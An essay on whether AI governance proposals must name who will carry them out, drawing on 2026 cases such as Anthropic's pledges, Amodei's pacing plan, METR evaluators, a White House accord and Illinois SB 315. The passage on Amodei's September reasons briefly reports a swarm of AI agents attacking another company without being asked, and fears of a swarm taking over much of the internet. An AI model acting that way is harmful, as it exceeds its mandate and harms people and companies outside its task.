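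A group with temporary leverage can use it to get something more lasting. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this idea to explain why European elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century. The elites feared revolution and could have promised to share their wealth. But the threat of revolution comes and goes, so the poor had no reason to believe the promise would outlast it. Extending the vote was a more credible concession because it gave the poor power that didn't depend on staying ready to revolt.

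The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are in a similar position. The automated AI research they worry about would also make their own work dispensable, so a threat to leave would be most effective before the automation succeeds, and they may not have long. They would do better to use that threat to get measures that would last after they lose this leverage, such as legal protection for whistleblowers or a public inspector with access to the training runs, than to get a chief executive's promise to consult them.

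## Whether a proposal must name who will carry it out

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* didn't name anyone to run the international effort they asked for. Some readers will think they left out the most important part, and others will think they were sensible to leave it open. These readers disagree about what a complete proposal has to contain, and there are three positions they might take:

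1. On the strict view, a proposal is incomplete unless its author names an implementing actor who could carry it out.
2. On the middle view, this is true only of proposals offered as guides to action now. Somebody who describes an ideal or a long-term aim may leave the actor open.
3. On the permissive view, no proposal is incomplete merely because its author names nobody.

"Could" here means that the actor is able to carry out the proposal, whether or not it is willing. A proposal that the US government should ban a kind of training satisfies the strict view even if the government doesn't want to ban it. An incomplete proposal may still be valuable, since it may describe an excellent arrangement even though its author has more work to do.

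### The case for always naming an actor

The main argument for the strict view comes from feasibility. An outcome is only ever feasible for some agent, so "a world body for AI is feasible" is unfinished in the way that "Lisbon is nearer" is unfinished. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Anyone who proposes an arrangement implies that it is feasible.
2. An arrangement is feasible only if some agent could bring it about.
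3. So anyone who proposes an arrangement implies that such an agent exists.
4. So a proposal is incomplete until its author names the agent.

The last step doesn't follow. You can know that somebody is able to open a bank's safe without knowing who, because no bank would buy a safe that nobody could open. In the same way, engineers might show that inspectors sent by any government could verify a limit on training from the chips' records. The argument does show that an author needs some reason to believe that an able agent exists. Authors usually find that reason by examining a candidate, so an author who can't describe even one should be less confident.

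A second argument is strategic. In a 2024 post for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock argued that AI governance needs a "theory of victory". They began with chess champion José Raúl Capablanca's advice to study the endgame first, because a player has to study the earlier stages in relation to it. Their endgame is existential security, in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. According to notes on the post by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a theory of victory combines an endgame with a plausible, prescriptive strategy for reaching it, and should hold up across a range of possible futures.

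A prescriptive strategy has to prescribe something to somebody, which supports the strict view. "Keep the risk negligible by limiting training" isn't prescriptive until the author says who sets the limit and who checks it. But a strategy is also supposed to hold up across many futures, which counts against relying on a single actor. A plan that depends on the US Congress fails if Congress is deadlocked or if the leading developer is in another country. An author can try to meet both demands by naming a different actor for each scenario, though the list soon gets long. The chess comparison also makes the task look easier than it is, because a chess player always knows who will make the next move.

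A more political worry is that the strict view favours those who already hold power. Only a few actors, perhaps two governments and a handful of companies, could control advanced AI today. If every proposal had to name one of them, authors would tend to write proposals that suited those actors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar complaint about a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere, but that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic.

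The strongest actor may also be the most dangerous one to choose. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, concentrates on three severe risks: a takeover by misaligned AI systems, wars caused by competition over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power in a small group. Naming the most powerful government available, because it could best prevent a takeover, may make the concentration of power more likely.

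Defenders of the strict view can reply that leaving out a name takes no power away from anybody. If someone proposes that "a trusted body" should hold the most capable systems, whoever is strongest at the time will claim to be that body. Naming the actor at least lets people object beforehand. This is a good reply, provided the proposal's author also says what the named actor would gain.

Requiring a proposal to name who will carry it out doesn't help when there is not yet anyone who could do so. Amodei's plan relies on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Somebody who proposed outside evaluators for AI companies in 2018 couldn't have named METR, because it didn't exist. Under this requirement the proposal would have been incomplete, and a funder who rejected incomplete proposals would have turned down a good idea.

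### The case for never requiring one

The best defence of the permissive view comes from two philosophers who deny that political theory has to guide action. G. A. Cohen thought that the question for political philosophy is what we should think about justice, even when the answer makes no difference to what we should do. He supported this in a 2003 article with an argument about facts and principles.

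Suppose someone thinks AI companies should admit inspectors because managers tend to understate risks. That fact supports the principle only if they also believe something else, perhaps that companies shouldn't expose people to risks they have concealed. If this belief rests on another fact, we can ask again why that fact matters. Cohen argued that the questions must end with a principle that rests on no facts. Facts about which organisations exist and what they can do therefore can't affect our deepest principles, although they affect nearly every rule and institution we derive from those principles.

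David Estlund calls a theory "hopeless" if it sets a standard that people could meet but never will. In a 2011 article, he asked what good such a theory would be, even if it were true. He answered that some intellectual work, including parts of higher mathematics, seems worth doing even if nobody finds a use for it.

People often defend theory that has no practical use by comparing it with basic research. Estlund uses the comparison to argue that some knowledge is valuable in itself, while others use it to argue that nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will become useful. For example, the mathematician G. H. Hardy believed in 1940 that number theory had no practical use, but since the 1970s cryptographers have used it to protect messages and payments. Similarly, no electoral commission can yet use a theory of how to divide votes between human beings and digital minds that can copy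 themselves, but one may need it later.

What is politically possible changes, and so do the actors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that calls to slow AI made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making later ones safe. By September 2026 he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, though he still opposed a complete halt. Anyone who had dropped the idea in 2023 because no leading company supported it would have dropped it too early.

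These arguments support theories better than they support proposals. Cohen was describing what justice is, so his argument does not excuse someone who proposes that the United Nations license every large training run from explaining how it could. The comparison with research is also limited, because mathematicians can check a proof that nobody uses, while the most important test of a design for a world body comes when people try to run it. And if AI might lock in bad arrangements within a few years, work that becomes useful after several decades may be too late. A foundation could still sensibly fund some of this work, but it should also fund plans that somebody could use sooner.

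### Advice for many kinds of actor

Bostrom and his co-authors say that their list of directions for policy, the "vector field", should be relevant to a wide range of actors, and that somebody still has to develop concrete policies from it. The abstract of an earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, mentions states, AI companies, investors and NGOs. A ministry and a pension fund can both give more weight to safety, so naming only one of them would have made the advice less useful. On the middle view, the list doesn't need to name who will carry it out, because whoever turns the advice into a bill or an investment policy has to say who will do what.

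Bostrom and colleagues more or less follow this division. To reduce failures of global coordination, they suggest that scholars and philanthropists invest more in understanding global governance. They also suggest that policymakers work on existing coordination problems, partly as practice for larger ones, and that international forums spend more time on hypothetical problems.

Another of their suggestions shows how leaving the actor open can go wrong. They say it might be worth favouring paths of AI development that give "some actor" a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if a catastrophic failure of coordination seemed likely. A reader in Washington and a reader in Beijing could both agree, each picturing their own government, but they would stop agreeing as soon as someone named the actor. Whether the suggestion is a good one depends mostly on who the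 actor is, so that question can't be left for further work.

An author can check whether her proposal needs to name an actor by imagining that the actor she trusts least carries it out. If companies and governments everywhere published figures on AI accidents, even the figures from a government she dislikes would be useful, as long as someone could check them. An emergency power to shut down every rival's data centres would be much worse if that government held it. If a proposal becomes much worse with a different actor, she should say whom she has in mind, or what would make an actor acceptable, even when she is describing an aim for the distant future.

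The middle view also invites evasion. An author can call her plan a vision when critics ask who would carry it out, and a strategy when a foundation asks what its money would achieve, so nobody can hold her to either description. This problem is close to Laurence's complaint about saying what "we" must do. It is a reason to make authors declare whether they are offering a vision or a strategy, but not to require all of them to name who would carry it out. With these two additions, the middle view seems to be the right one.

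### Naming actors in 2026

Several measures from 2026 did specify who should act. They differ in what the actors had to do and whether anybody could make them do it.

| Measure | Who was named | What was binding | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's changed pledge, February | Anthropic | The company's own policy, which it could rewrite | Whether Anthropic had a significant lead over competitors |
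| Amodei's three steps, September | AI companies and governments | Nothing in law, though Anthropic committed itself to the first step | Common limits among companies, and agreement between governments |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies and President Trump | Nothing in law | Each company's willingness, and the auditors it chose |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers that meet a definition | Audit duties, where the bill has the force of law | Auditors, state officials, courts and Congress |

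### A pledge that depended on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was a very clear case of naming an actor, since the company named itself and had full power to keep the promise. In February 2026 it dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

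So naming an actor that can carry out a proposal doesn't ensure that it will. Naming one did let outsiders see who had changed course, which they couldn't have done if the pledge had been that "the industry" would pause.

One way to deal with competition is a conditional commitment, a promise to act if others do. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to pause, and each values the results as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

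| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 | 2 |

In the earlier example of a race between two companies, each did best by racing alone. Here each does best if both pause, perhaps because its managers think racing alone could still end in a disaster that would hit them too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a reason for states to see things this way. They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence: that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that, on the same assumptions, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

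With these payoffs, a company will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. If it thinks the other will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only when *p* is above two thirds, so two companies that both want a pause can still both race because neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

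If each company promises to pause on 1 March provided the other does the same, neither risks much by promising. If one refuses, the other keeps racing and gets 2, and if both agree and keep their word, both get 4. The promise needs a common date, because neither company will ever pause if each waits for the other to pause first.

The pause also needs someone to check that both companies comply. Suppose outside evaluators would quickly notice if one company kept racing, so that the company that had paused could resume work and end up with 1 instead of 0. Pausing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is better than racing whenever *p* is above a half. If racing while the other paused gave a company its best outcome, as in the earlier example, evaluators would help less, and the companies would also need a penalty for breaking the promise.

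A commitment that depends on what other companies do must also name those companies. A company that promises to pause "if the rest of the industry does" can nearly always find one that hasn't paused. The choice of condition matters too. If two companies are level and each will pause only when it has a significant lead, neither will pause, even if both would rather stop. It would work much better for them if each promised to pause if the other does.

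### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were speeding up the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anybody asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He then proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
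2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support. He also asked governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators.

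Amodei's rivals responded warmly but promised less than he had asked for. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The US and Chinese governments, which matter most for the third step, were less receptive. The blogger Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

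Anthropic has since carried out much of the first step. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public. Other evaluators got less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

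Karpf had predicted in September that such an arrangement would fail without state backing. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Karpf answered that banks admit supervisors because governments make them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, and that they aren't independent if people with a stake in Anthropic pay them well. METR's right to publish its findings partly addresses these concerns, but Karpf's main point still stands because Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies' commitments but thinks neither has given evaluators all the access it promised.

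At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a way of pacing progress at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and regators could block a release or a training run. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set the capability levels at which further training needed better safeguards, and Amodei didn't suggest figures.

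Anthropic adopted a weaker version at once. It put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and set itself a 14-day waiting period, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Diario TI reports that Amodei described these measures as experiments and did not commit to them permanently. The delay costs Anthropic money, which counts in its favour. But the gap between 14 days and 60 gives some idea how much the company was willing to do before a law also bound its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing new models in the meantime, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

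Other politicians wanted to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar wrote that "laws are better" than blog posts, and Amodei agreed with him on this.

### An accord and a statute

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator would also check the monitoring,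 and a committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

The signatories were more precise about actors inside the companies than outside them. A reader knows which committee should receive a bad report, but not who the auditor is or what the government will do if the committee ignores it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies had no common auditor and no single method of testing, and would meet regularly to work out standards. None of the four layers gave Trump, the most powerful signatory, anything to do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms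 more critically as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

It is hard to say what the Accord had changed by December. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the kind of outside check that the signatories promised, but Anthropic had committed to it more than two weeks before the signing. To credit the Accord, we would need to find a company that let in an auditor because of it.

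Illinois SB 315, by contrast, puts audit duties on developers that meet a definition. Where such duties are law, they apply to a developer even if it has promised nothing. A definition can also cover a company that doesn't exist yet. If a new developer overtook all six signatories of the Accord next year, it would have no obligations under the Accord, but it would have legal ones under any statute whose definition it met.

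Legislators who name actors by defining a category also run a risk, because companies can change to fall outside it. If the duties began at a certain revenue, for example, a developer might put its most capable models into a subsidiary that earned less. Besides developers, an audit law needs competent auditors and state officials who act on bad audits. Congress could also override a state's rules with a federal law. Mowshowitz and Amodei both oppose doing this broadly, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to require more.

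### Why the cases don't settle the question

Naming an actor who can carry out a proposal alone does not guarantee that it will be carried out, since Anthropic could have kept the February pledge alone and did not. In the other cases, Anthropic did admit its evaluators, which it could do alone, while the common limits, which required other parties, remained a proposal.

The cases don't show whether naming an actor makes adoption more likely. There are only four, and there are no similar proposals without a named actor to compare them with. In addition, Amodei named Anthropic for a step he already wanted it to take, and the six companies named in the Accord were the ones willing to sign it. When authors name actors who have already agreed, proposals that name actors will be adopted more often even if the naming has no effect. Better evidence would come from following many proposals on similar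 subjects over several years, some with named actors and some without, and recording how willing the obvious actors were at the start.

The reason to name an actor doesn't depend on how such a study would turn out. If people know which actor is supposed to carry out a proposal, they can ask whether it is able to, whether they want it to have the power, and later whether it did what it promised.

### What to disclose

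What an author owes her readers on this subject depends on what she is offering them.

| The proposal is offered as | What its author should say about actors |
|---|---|
| An ideal | That she is asking nobody to carry it out yet. What kinds of institution she has assumed, and whether the ideal would still be attractive if people she distrusts ran them. |
| An aim | Which kinds of actor could work towards it, and what each could do. Who would gain power on the way. If no able actor exists, what would have to change first. |
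| A next step | Who would carry it out, by name or by a definition that others can apply. What that actor can do alone, whose agreement the rest depends on, and what happens if they refuse. Who could get the step adopted. Which parts are binding, and who can change them. |

A philosopher who proposes, as an ideal, that a world body should control the most capable AI systems need not name anyone to carry it out, as long as she says she has assumed that people can remove the body's members. A foundation that adopts the proposal as an aim should add that states would have to create the body, that researchers could work on inspection methods in the meantime, and that the states leading in AI would probably write its rules. Someone who wants a parliament to vote for a treaty this year has to say which governments must ratify it before it takes effect, which agency will inspect the data centres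 until the body exists, and whether the country would still be bound if the United States or China stayed out.

Long plans usually combine steps that a particular actor could take now with steps that nobody is yet ready to carry out. MIRI's draft agreement has immediate steps for particular actors and a halt that no government yet supports. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model begins with share sales that a company could start under existing law, but later relies on promises that only a government can make. Authors should state separately for each part who, if anyone, would carry it out, so that a reader who accepts the early steps can see how much of the rest still has nobody to do it.
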